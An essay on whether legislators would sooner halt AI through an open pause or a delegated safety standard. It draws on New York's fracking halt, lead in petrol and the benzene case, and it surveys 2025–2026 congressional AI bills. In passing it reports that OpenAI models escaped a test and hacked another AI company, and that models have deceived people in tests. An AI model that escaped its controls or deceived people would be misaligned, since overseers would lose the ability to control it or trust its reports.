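Fracking releases gas by pumping water, sand and chemicals into rock at high pressure until it cracks. By 2008 companies wanted to use a large-scale version, with long horizontal wells, in the shale under New York's Southern Tier, a struggling region on the Pennsylvania border. That July Governor David Paterson signed a bill the industry wanted, which updated the rules on spacing such wells. At the same time he told the Department of Environmental Conservation to update its old environmental review of gas drilling. The state issued no permits for the new method during the review.

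The halt followed from the state's environmental review law and the governor's instruction. No legislator had voted for it, and at first it looked like an ordinary delay. The department published a draft in 2009 and received thousands of objections.

In 2010 both chambers passed a moratorium by large majorities, although legislators could have let the department take the blame for as long as the review lasted. The moratorium would have expired in May 2011. Paterson vetoed the bill in December, in his last weeks in office, because it would also have stopped conventional wells and put people out of work. He instead ordered the department to revise its draft and to withhold permits for large-scale horizontal fracking in the meantime.

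The 2010 vote fits poorly with the blame-shifting account. An agency was already stopping the activity, so legislators who feared blame had no need to get involved. They evidently thought a short, open pause would please voters, much as their successors did with data centres in 2026. After the veto, the Assembly passed further moratoria that the Senate did not take up, and the decision stayed with the executive.

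### "I'm not a scientist"

Andrew Cuomo became governor in January 2011. That summer his environmental department proposed allowing fracking in most of the shale but banning it around the water supplies of New York City and Syracuse. Opposition grew, and in 2012 the department asked the state's health commissioner to examine the risks. The review continued through Cuomo's 2014 re-election campaign. Zephyr Teachout, a law professor who wanted a ban, won about a third of the vote against him in the Democratic primary.

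Six weeks after he won the general election, Cuomo held a televised cabinet meeting. Howard Zucker, the acting health commissioner, said that the evidence left too many questions about health unanswered and that he would not want his own family to live near fracking. Joseph Martens, the environmental commissioner, said he would prohibit it. Cuomo presented the decision as theirs, saying, "I'm not a scientist." In June 2015 the environmental department issued its findings statement, the formal document that closed the review and officially banned large-scale fracking.

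This sequence closely fits blame avoidance. The issue divided Cuomo's supporters, and he handed it to two officials he had chosen and could replace. The announcement came just after an election. By contrast, when Governor Hochul paused permits for large data centres in 2026, she announced the pause as her own decision.

But the commissioners also did real work. Zucker's department reviewed a fast-growing body of research and found that nobody had shown fracking's health risks to be low enough or controllable enough. It advised against going ahead until the science could settle the matter. This conclusion depended on the burden of proof, since the department did not find that fracking certainly harmed people's health. A governor with no political worries might have asked for the same review and accepted its result, but he would have had less reason to disclaim the decision in public.

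The economic case for drilling had weakened too. Gas prices had fallen since 2008, and in 2014 the state's highest court had confirmed that towns could ban drilling. Prohibiting fracking therefore cost the industry less than it would have six years earlier.

Cuomo's deference persuaded few people that he had no part in the ban. Landowners who had hoped to lease their land to gas companies blamed him, as did the industry and Republican politicians. Some towns in the Southern Tier talked about joining Pennsylvania. Environmental groups held a rally in Albany to thank him. He seems to have kept much of both the credit and the blame, though nobody knows how much worse the reaction would have been if he had announced the ban as his own.

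The halt was an administrative decision until April 2020, when the Legislature wrote it into law as part of the state budget. The statute was harder to undo than the findings statement, which a later governor's officials could have reopened. By then legislators had little to fear from the issue. The large budget bill also spared them a separate vote on fracking, so even the open ban exposed them to less blame than the moratorium both chambers had passed ten years before.

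### What carries over to a legislature voting on AI

| | California's nuclear law | New York's fracking halt |
|---|---|---|
| What was missing | A proven, federally approved way to dispose of waste | A finished review, then enough evidence about health |
| Who could end the halt | The Energy Commission, subject to the Legislature, or the Legislature by repeal | The governor's environmental department, until 2020 |
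| Votes along the way | The 1976 law, then committee votes on exemptions | A moratorium in 2010, which the governor vetoed |
| Whom critics blamed | The law and the lawmakers who passed it | Mainly Governor Cuomo |
| Time without a statute ordering an outright stop | 50 years so far | Nearly 12 years |

A governor tried to shift the blame in New York, which limits what we can learn from his case about Bill B. Like Mills in Maine, he was far more visible than any one legislator, and he had appointed the officials he deferred to. A legislator could probably distance herself from an agency's decision more successfully, but she also has less blame to avoid. New York's legislators did not create the fracking halt or ask the commissioners to take responsibility for it.

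California is the closer match because its legislators wrote the condition themselves. But its Energy Commission cannot easily declare that an approved method of disposal exists when the federal government has approved none, even if the governor wants it to, and the condition has survived governors of both parties. Bill B lets the agency decide what a developer must show. In that respect it is more like New York's review, where one department proposed to allow fracking in 2011 and forbade it four years later. Legislators who wanted an AI halt to last could copy California and name a condition that somebody outside the agency has to fulfil, but they would then have to explain before the vote why nobody had fulfilled it.

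Two long halts cannot show that standards pass more often than open pauses, because a search for halts that rested on an agency's finding turns up only the standards that passed. A proper comparison would include every proposal of either kind and count how many became law. The failed standards would include Proposition 15 and the nearly identical initiatives that voters in Oregon and Colorado rejected in November 1976, even though those two initiatives would have spared existing plants.

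Vermont's legislature, by contrast, chose to vote openly on each nuclear plant rather than act through an agency. A 1975 law required both houses to approve a plant before it could get its certificate. The law set no standard for that decision, so legislators could refuse a plant for any reason.

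## How AI bills of both kinds fared in Congress in 2025 and 2026

Members of Congress proposed both open restrictions on AI and bills that would let officials stop a dangerous model. Congress had enacted none of these bills by 5 December 2026. There are no final votes to compare, so the evidence consists of who sponsored each bill, how far it got and what its opponents said.

### The moratorium and the superintelligence ban

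Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats, sponsored both open restrictions. The first was the AI Data Center Moratorium Act of March 2026, for which Representative Ocasio-Cortez planned a companion bill in the House. Noor reports in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* that construction would stop as soon as the bill became law. It could resume only after Congress passed further laws to limit data centres' environmental harm, hold down utility bills, prevent job losses and share AI companies' wealth with the public. The bill would also bar American firms from exporting AI chips to countries without similar protections.

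Sanders's moratorium is in one respect a more open pause than Bill A, which lapses after three years if Congress does nothing. The moratorium would continue until both chambers agreed on a long list of contentious laws. No agency could end it, so members would answer for how long it lasted as well as for starting it. Noor thought Sanders's bill was highly unlikely to pass the Senate.

Sanders announced the second bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 3 September with Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. According to their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause "advanced AI development" until a new cabinet-level agency was running and had established rules and a process for reviewing models. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar,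 Sanders* (2026) reports that developers would then have to submit plans to the agency before development and get its approval before public deployment.

The bill is therefore a hybrid. Legislators would openly vote for the ban and the pause, as with Bill A, but officials would decide when the pause ended and which models the public could use, as with Bill B. The pause would last until the new department wrote its rules, so delay would prolong it, whereas delay in writing Bill B's rule would postpone the halt. A president who disliked the pause would therefore have to staff the department quickly and have it write lenient rules.

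Officials would have to interpret even the permanent ban. The summary defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Casar also highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive humans or modify their own functions. Existing models have deceived people in tests, so a strict reading might outlaw products already on sale. Bill A avoids this problem by counting operations, but this makes its limit cruder.

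The sponsors found a way to share responsibility for a stop without relying on the agency, so legislators can evidently try to shift blame for an open pause too. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, cited statements by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic that they would stop or pause development if they could not make their systems safe. It presented the bill as a way to hold the companies to those statements. A member who voted for the pause could therefore tell an angry investor that the companies had promised to stop anyway.

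Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but it faced long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Associated Press' *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, opposed a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the safety group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

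### Bills that let officials act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a much more cautious bill in 2025. It would give the Energy Department 90 days to start evaluating models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department would estimate the likelihood of incidents such as a loss of control or an attack on critical infrastructure, and within 360 days it would have to send Congress a detailed recommendation for federal oversight. MIRI, a research institute that warns of catastrophe from superintelligence, notes in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* that even nationalisation would be an option. The bill's text, on congress.wiki, calls for standards and licensing requirements based on the test results.

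Hawley and Blumenthal would delegate the investigation but leave the decision on a permanent system to Congress. A wish for expertise explains this better than a wish to avoid blame, because the hard choice would return to legislators within about a year, though they could still ignore the recommendation.

The AI Kill Switch Act would delegate more. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, days after news broke that OpenAI models had escaped a test and hacked another AI company. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to do so after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill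 Switch* (2026)). The federal cybersecurity agency would decide which models and incidents the law covered. A company that defied a shutdown order could owe up to $20 million a day (Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026)).

The bill's sponsors openly put the power to shut down a model in its title. They could claim credit for a power that sounds reassuring while leaving the executive to decide each time whether to use it. The power would also apply only in emergencies, when few voters would object to switching a model off.

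The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed of the delegated bills. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it the same day with five original cosponsors, including Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, a new under secretary of commerce would write rules and license independent organisations to assess the largest developers. An assessor that decided a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend the model's development, deployment or internal use.

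The emergency powers in the FRONTIER Act include stopping training, but the bill makes a long stop difficult. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the secretary could renew the final order only by making a new finding. If the company challenged an order at a hearing, the secretary would have to justify it, whereas under Bill B the company has to prove its case. METR's doubts about Anthropic's safety evidence might lead a strict agency to refuse approval under Bill B, but they would not support an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act.

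The act also sets a standard for adequate safeguards that developers could plausibly meet. Assessors would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, a much less demanding test than whether anyone can rule out a catastrophe. These terms come from the July bill, which Trahan proposed revising in November.

The newest proposal, the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act, is still an outline. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released it on 19 November and said they were still seeking advice on the text. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports and create "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that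 posed a serious and immediate danger. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, it would let states adopt stronger rules.

The table also includes a Senate draft that Ted Cruz, John Thune and Amy Klobuchar negotiated in 2026. The last column gives an objection to each bill or to bills of its kind.

| Proposal | What would stop | Who would decide | Sponsors | Furthest stage | Stated objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
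| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | New data centres, until Congress passes protections | Congress | An independent and a Democrat | Introduced, March 2026 | China would take the lead |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence for good; advanced development until rules exist | Congress, then a new department | An independent and a Democrat | Unveiled, September 2026 | No pause without an international agreement |
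| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | No general stop; tests, then advice to Congress | The Energy Department on tests, Congress on what follows | A Republican and a Democrat | Introduced, 2025 | The industry can police itself |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A dangerous model in an emergency | The Homeland Security Secretary | A Democrat and a Republican | Introduced, July 2026 | The government already has enough power |
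| FRONTIER Act | A model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | The Commerce Secretary | Six members from both parties | Introduced, July 2026 | It would override state laws |
| Cruz-Klobuchar-Thune draft | The release of a model judged unsafe | The government, subject to challenge in court | Two Republicans and a Democrat | Private draft, September 2026 | It would be too lenient and override state laws |
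| SAFE AI Act | A model that poses a serious and immediate danger | Federal officials | Two Democrats and a Republican | Outline, November 2026 | The industry can police itself |

### Objections from the top

House Speaker Mike Johnson and President Trump rejected other limits on AI as well as open restrictions. In September, Johnson said that the companies could regulate themselves and did not need the government to tell them to slow down. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes him as adding that "we cannot have a moratorium on the development of AI", because America would lose its edge to China. Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the government already had great power over the companies.

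The June export-control order, which took Claude Fable 5 offline, supports the last point. But Trump's argument left either kind of bill little chance of passing. A member might have hoped that a technical standard would avoid the hostility a moratorium met. The standard would still have had to get past a Speaker and a president who saw no need for it.

On 17 September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The day before, the House had passed a bill that would require state utility regulators to consider making data centres pay the full cost of the new power they need. According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs was the only step Congress could plausibly take before the November elections.

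### How the Senate talks stalled

The Cruz-Klobuchar-Thune draft seemed to have better prospects. Thune was the Senate majority leader, Cruz chaired the Commerce Committee, which would handle the bill, and Klobuchar was the senior Democrat in the talks. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarised what two Senate aides and others had told Reuters about its terms. Developers would have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators had not settled how much power the government would have.

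They also discussed letting the Commerce Secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). This was the closest the bipartisan proposals came to Bill B. But a developer that took reasonable steps could comply even if it couldn't show that its model was safe, so the duty might not have stopped anyone.

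Senate talks on a bipartisan AI safety bill gained momentum and then stalled within three weeks in September 2026. Current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had just warned publicly that their companies' products could threaten human existence. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported renewed disagreement over how far the bill should go. By 16 September, the window for acting before the election was "essentially shut", according to *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). On 29 September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported a standstill. Cruz said he was frustrated that the negotiators had no bipartisan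 agreement. Any committee action would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress.

One issue senators disagreed on was who would test the models. Klobuchar said any agreement had to make developers work with government experts to verify and test them. Cruz wanted a role for "independent judges", according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, was not part of the talks. In October she proposed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, set standards, and that the government and outside groups test models continuously. Senator Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican, thought the industry should first work out how to regulate itself, and that Congress could then write some of its rules into law.

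Senators also disagreed about whether to override state AI laws, as the draft would have done. Cruz said a federal standard had to deal with the growing "patchwork" of state laws, while Cantwell opposed an override if the federal standard was too weak. This dispute was connected to the one over testing, because states would give up more in an override if the federal tests were lenient. Stan identified testing as the main fight, while Gold emphasised how far the bill should go. It is unclear from the senators' public statements which mattered more.

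None of these politicians named blame as the obstacle, but they would be unlikely to do so in public. If they had mainly wanted someone else to take responsibility for stopping a model, either a government laboratory or a private auditor might have been acceptable. Their argument over who should do the testing suggests that they cared what the tests would find and what would happen next, as Epstein and O'Halloran's theory would predict.

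Fear of blame may still have affected the timing. Cruz had cancelled an earlier committee session before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Johnson had signalled the House would not act before a recess that lasted until after the election. Republicans therefore did not have to choose on the record between Trump, who opposed regulation, and voters worried about AI. Keeping a bill off the agenda is the first of Weaver's strategies. But Senator John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, blamed the delay on a tight schedule and other priorities, and without an agreed text there was little to vote on. Cruz also blocked a separate bill for an AI Safety Board, so his support for one form of delegation did not extend to all of them.

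An earlier fight over state laws reveals more about traceability. On 4 June, three Republicans and three Democrats, including Obernolte and Trahan, released a 269-page draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. It would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Trahan's office wrote that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but the draft did not distinguish this from overriding them.

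The softer wording did not spare her from public pressure. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the AI safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation began an advertising campaign in Massachusetts that same week, urging her to oppose a ban on state AI legislation. The group had linked a particular member to a technical clause seven weeks before she and her colleagues introduced the bill, and before the clause had affected anyone in Massachusetts. AI companies could run the same kind of advertisement against a member who supported a strict version of Bill B.

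### An accord without a vote

On 29 September, the day of the report that the talks had stalled, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that did not need the senators' approval. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, so the accord has no connection with the ban that Sanders and Casar proposed. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

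For a legislator who wants to avoid blame, the accord has an advantage over both bills because she never has to vote on it. She can criticise the president and the companies if the commitments fail, though she gets almost no credit if they work. The accord doesn't prove that members wanted this outcome, since a president opposed to new laws had his own reasons for preferring commitments.

It might also weaken the case for a statute by making some members think the problem is already being handled. Hawley reacted the opposite way to the administration's earlier informal testing, saying in September that he was glad of it but wanted "a little more process around it", so that the country could be sure the tests would continue. An outside audit can likewise satisfy one member and lead another to seek compulsory audits.

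### Why the sponsor lists do not settle the question

All five delegated proposals in the table had sponsors from both parties, and neither open restriction had a Republican sponsor. This is weak evidence that a technical standard is easier to enact, because the delegated proposals would also stop far less, which could itself explain their broader support. Three of them allow emergency orders against particular models, the Senate draft would let the government block the release of certain models, and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would begin with tests. The Sanders-Casar bill contains the restriction closest to a strict version of Bill B, compulsory approval before deployment.

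Republicans may have joined the delegated bills because officials would make the decisions, or because those decisions would rarely hurt anyone. Both explanations fit all seven proposals. Telling them apart would require either a mild open restriction, such as a six-month pause on a narrow kind of training, or a delegated standard that sponsors expected to stop every leading developer, and the table contains neither.

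In the earlier example, a legislator gained 4,200 votes for passing a safety law whatever the agency did, and would lose 10,000 if she took all the blame for a halt. If she thought the chance of a halt was only 10%, she would support the law even if she expected to take all the blame. At 90%, she would support it only if the agency took most of the blame. Bipartisan support for emergency powers that officials may never use is therefore weak evidence that shifting blame could get a lasting halt passed.

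Steinhauser's reactions suggest that a bill's content mattered to him at least as much as whether it used delegation or an open vote. He supported the Kill Switch Act but opposed the June draft's override of state laws, although both bills relied on delegation. He also withheld his endorsement from the superintelligence ban. But he does not face voters, so legislators may weigh the same bills differently.

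Who wrote the bills may matter too, since some Republicans would hesitate to join Sanders on almost anything, let alone a demand that AI companies share their wealth. Solender notes that most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so sponsors who hope to pass a bill look for partners in the other party from the start. A member who mainly wants to take a position needs them less. The Associated Press treated the Sanders-Casar bill partly as a sign of how progressives would approach AI in the 2026 and 2028 elections.

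Sponsorship is a poor guide to how the deciding members would vote. Sponsors want the public to know they support a bill, whereas blame shifting is supposed to win over members who would rather not be noticed. Only a recorded vote on comparable bills would show how those members behave. Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the Kill Switch Act received one before the election, though both had bipartisan sponsors. The Senate negotiators had the majority leader's help but did not produce a public text.

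### After the midterms

Hendrix and Jackson (2026) report in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* that Democrats won both chambers in November and will take control on 3 January 2027. Bills that have not become law by then will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Johnson, Thune and Cruz will no longer control which bills get a hearing or a vote. Cantwell could return as chair of the Commerce Committee with a framework that so far includes little on enforcement. A committee aide said the penalties would emerge in discussions.

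The new majority will still need Republican votes. Hickenlooper (2026), a Democratic senator from Colorado, wrote on 19 November that his party could hold as many as 56 Senate seats. With 56, Democrats would need four Republican votes to reach 60, and 11 to override a veto if all senators voted. An override would also require a two-thirds majority in the House. An open pause and a strict standard would both face these requirements while Trump remained president.

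Some Democratic senators are already competing over AI and expect credit for acting on it, at least while that means evaluation and liability. *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (Associated Press, 2026) describes a debate among them about how to set guardrails quickly. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who is challenging Chuck Schumer for majority leader, has promised to advance bipartisan bills that would require independent evaluation of leading AI companies and make developers liable for the risks they create (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). Senator Hickenlooper called the next two years an "audition" in which Democrats could show voters that they can deliver on AI safety, among other priorities. He wants a select committee partly so that Americans will trust his party on AI.

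Hickenlooper also asked the next leader to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop themselves or other models without human instruction. Cantwell's framework would instead have a federal agency write standards for it, with closer review of systems that might bypass safety controls. If both ideas become bills, Congress will have an open ban and a delegated standard for the same activity from the same party. Comparing how they fare would still be imperfect unless members expected the standard to stop as much as the ban.

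## What a halt by standard costs in accountability

If Congress passed a safety standard that no developer could meet, voters would live under a halt that few of their representatives had openly supported. Legal scholars have argued for decades about whether laws made this way are democratic. They were mostly thinking about pollution and workplace hazards, but their arguments also apply to Bill B.

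### Lead in petrol

David Schoenbrod, a law professor, turned against delegation through his experience leading the Natural Resources Defense Council's lawsuits over lead in petrol in the 1970s. Schoenbrod (1999), in *Delegation and Democracy*, argues that legislators take credit for promising a popular goal and leave agency officials with the blame for its costs and disappointments. Members of Congress vote on the record but help constituents deal with the agency without any published record, so the same member can help both sides of a dispute.

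In *Separation of Powers and the Powers That Be*, Schoenbrod (1986) contrasts a law that forbids a factory to emit more than a set number of pounds of a pollutant with one that forbids it to emit more than an agency considers reasonable. He calls the first a rule and the second only a goal. He does not object to vague wording as such. Much of the Clean Air Act is extremely detailed, but most of the detail concerns how the agency should make rules, not what polluters must do. Bill A, the open pause, is a rule in Schoenbrod's sense, and Bill B is a goal.

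In his view, accountability comes from the fight over a bill on the floor of Congress. If a bill sets a limit of X pounds, any member can propose Y pounds instead, and local newspapers will report how their representative voted. The Clean Air Act of 1970 passed almost unanimously. One of the few provisions members fought over stated an actual limit, a 90% cut in three pollutants from new cars.

Congress treated lead differently, although it was the air pollution problem on most people's minds in 1970. According to Schoenbrod (2021), in *An Open Letter to President-Elect Biden*, legislators knew that new cars would need unleaded petrol, because lead would ruin the devices that cut their other emissions. It was harder to decide what to do about the 100 million older cars that would still be on the road in 1975. Scientists warned that lead harmed health, while refiners and makers of lead additives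 disputed this and said limits would make driving more expensive. Congress authorised the Environmental Protection Agency to limit lead if health required it, and promised that the agency would protect health by a deadline in May 1976.

The agency required unleaded petrol for new cars in 1973 but put off a decision about older cars. Schoenbrod sued, and a court ordered the agency to decide. The agency then issued a rule so weak that it would not affect emissions until 1977. *Administrative Rulemaking*, Schoenbrod's testimony to Congress, lists 17 proposals between 1976 and 1986 to weaken or strengthen the rules. He blames pressure from the White House and members of both parties, including some liberal Democrats.

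The EPA all but banned leaded petrol in 1985, after large refiners asked it to. So many older cars had been scrapped by then that selling two kinds of fuel no longer made sense, but a refiner that stopped alone risked losing customers to smaller rivals. Congress did not require the complete removal of lead until 1990, when it set a deadline of 1996, according to the Cry Wolf Project's *Phase Out of Leaded Gasoline*.

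Schoenbrod thinks a Congress unable to delegate would have halved the lead in petrol by 1975. He estimates that this would have saved about 50,000 lives and spared 100,000 children severe brain damage. His guess is plausible, because the same Congress made a hard choice when it limited car emissions. But members forced to choose might have left lead out of the act, leaving him no deadline to enforce in court. The legislators who later urged the agency to go easy on refiners would also have had a vote on any limit. The evidence that politicians put pressure on the agency is stronger than the estimate of what Congress would have done if it could not delegate. A 1976 book by a former deputy head of the agency describes the White House's part in that pressure.

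Schoenbrod argues that relying on Congress to repeal rules it dislikes, as defenders of delegation often do, reverses the burden the Constitution imposes. A new law needs the approval of both chambers, whereas an agency's rule survives if either chamber does nothing. Agencies issued thousands of rules in the first 18 months of the Congressional Review Act, which created a fast track for repealing them, but the Senate voted on one and the House on none. Congress has used the act more since, mostly just after the presidency has changed parties. A halt under Bill B could likewise last for years because nobody forced a vote, as California's nuclear halt has.

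### The benzene case

Benzene is an industrial chemical found in petrol and solvents, and heavy exposure to it can cause leukaemia. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration cut the workplace limit from 10 parts per million to 1. The agency had not shown that anyone got leukaemia from exposure at 10 parts per million. It presumed that no amount of a cancer-causing substance was safe, so it set the lowest limit that industry could feasibly meet. The Supreme Court struck the limit down in 1980, but no opinion won a majority.

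In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, Justice William Rehnquist agreed with the result for a reason of his own. He thought Congress had faced a clear but difficult choice between weighing workers' lives against the cost to industry and putting lives above everything short of massive disruption to an industry. In his view, Congress left that choice unresolved when it told the Secretary of Labor to prevent serious harm to workers "to the extent feasible".

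Rehnquist traced the phrase's history. An early version of the clause would have required a safe level of exposure, or no exposure where no safe level was known. Senator Jacob Javits objected that this might demand absolute safety, and a committee added the word "feasibly". Senator Peter Dominick still warned that the clause could, "if literally applied, close every business in this nation", and tried to delete it. He then accepted a compromise that limited the clause to toxic substances and similar hazards and changed "most adequately and feasibly assures" to "most adequately assures, to the extent feasible". Rehnquist called the feasibility requirement a legislative mirage that members could interpret however they liked. He would have struck the clause down as an unconstitutional delegation, because on fundamental choices "the buck stops with Congress" and with the president when he signs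 or vetoes a bill.

Dominick had warned his colleagues about something close to a de facto halt, and they responded by adopting a word whose meaning they never settled. A public warning before the vote therefore doesn't guarantee that legislators will make the decision themselves. Their motive is less clear, because Rehnquist himself wrote that the issue was so divisive that a compromise may have been impossible. This suggests that senators needed wording they could agree on at least as much as someone to blame.

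Four other justices held instead that "safe" does not mean "risk-free", and that the agency had to find a significant risk before it could tighten the limit, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's summary of the case. The agency could not simply make industry prove that some level of exposure was safe. Bill B expressly makes developers prove their models safe, so that objection would not apply directly. But a court could adopt the same definition of "safe" and forbid the agency to demand that a developer rule out catastrophe, which might end the halt without a vote in Congress.

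### The case for letting agencies decide

Jerry Mashaw, also a law professor, argued in *Prodelegation* (1985) that administrators should make political decisions, and he developed the argument in a 1997 book that Schoenbrod quotes at length. In Mashaw's view, voters elect a representative to deal with issues that nobody can foresee, so knowing whether she generally sides with labour or business helps them more than knowing how she voted on one clause, over which she probably had little control. Mashaw accepts that legislators use broad delegations to avoid hard choices. But few voters read statutes, and he thinks a legislator can hide just as much in hundreds of pages of technical provisions.

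He also points out that legislators have to vote to delegate, and that voters who dislike vague laws can remove the people who pass them. Given that, he asks, "how is it that we are not being represented?" Finally, he argues that broad statutes let an administration respond to what voters want without waiting for Congress to rewrite the law.

Schoenbrod replies that voters never get to choose between candidates who delegate and candidates who do not, because both parties delegate. He also distinguishes responsiveness from responsibility. An administration may give people what they want, but they may still be unable to hold anyone responsible when it does not.

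In *Delegation and Democracy*, his contribution to the same symposium as Schoenbrod's, Peter Schuck (1999) accepts most of Mashaw's case but finds it implausible that a phrase like "protect the public health" generally reveals more about a legislator than a specific trade-off does. His own reason for preferring agencies is that people can take part more effectively there. A citizen can tell what the law will mean for her, and whether to object, only when an agency proposes a particular limit, and objecting usually takes fewer resources than lobbying Congress. Schuck also thinks American legislators may be too accountable, because they worry so much about the next election that they neglect problems whose solutions hurt now and help later. People who fear a future AI catastrophe would say that preventing one is exactly this kind of problem.

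Schoenbrod argues that the public participation Schuck describes is really participation by the leaders of interest groups, because ordinary people lack the lawyers and experts they would need to take part. Under Bill B, AI companies would certainly have both, and safety organisations would have some. A worker who expected to lose her job if a laboratory cancelled its next model could send a comment, but she would find it hard to challenge an agency's reading of a safety case.

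Public choice scholars, who analyse politics as the behaviour of rational, self-interested people, are known for disliking delegation. Aranson and colleagues, who developed the blame-shifting theory, are an example. Spence (2002), in *A Public Choice Progressivism, Continued*, argues that the same method can support delegation. He and Frank Cross had used a formal model to show why rational voters might prefer to delegate. They reasoned that expert officials would be better at reaching the decisions voters would want. In the earlier example based on Fox and Jordan's work, delegation likewise produced more right decisions about a halt, even though some representatives used it to deceive voters. A voter who cared mainly about getting the decision right could accept that trade-off.

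Stiglitz argues in *Delegating for Trust* that Congress may also delegate because agencies have to follow procedures that make their decisions transparent and their reasoning credible. On this view, an agency's decision to halt AI might deserve more trust than a vote in Congress, even if the agency's officials knew no more about AI than legislators did.

### Holding the president responsible

Voters elect the president but not the heads of agencies. Before she joined the Supreme Court, Kagan argued in the *Harvard Law Review* that when Congress delegates power to executive officials, it should generally be presumed to let the president direct how they use it. She thought presidential direction made agencies more accountable and more effective. If she is right, voters who dislike a halt under Bill B know to blame the president, who could have told the agency to read "safe" differently.

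A president can take responsibility for a policy that lacks a majority in Congress, as Bill Clinton did with tobacco. The Food and Drug Administration had long said that it could not regulate cigarettes unless their makers made health claims for them. In 1995 it proposed restricting cigarette advertising and sales anyway, and Clinton personally approved the proposals. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes this kind of delegation, the Washington Post then reported that Clinton had given the agency the authority to regulate cigarettes. This was legally wrong, since only Congress can give an agency power, but it made clear to readers who was responsible. Cato objects that Congress would never have passed such rules itself.

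But Clinton wanted the credit. A president who expects blame can stay in the background, because no law requires the president to sign an agency's rule. Schoenbrod adds that a presidential election turns on so many issues that one rule rarely affects it, whereas in a single congressional district, an issue that moves 5% of voters from the incumbent to the challenger changes the margin by ten points. That comparison is weaker for AI, because a halt that crashed the stock market could easily become a leading issue in a presidential race, although a president in a second term could not run again.

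The Supreme Court's 2026 decision on dismissals strengthens Kagan's case for holding the president responsible. A president who can dismiss the head of the AI agency at any time cannot plausibly claim to be powerless over its rulings. But Stephenson (2008), in *Optimal Control of the Bureaucracy*, argues that most voters are better off if agencies are moderately insulated from politicians, even when the politicians are more responsive and the agencies have no special expertise.

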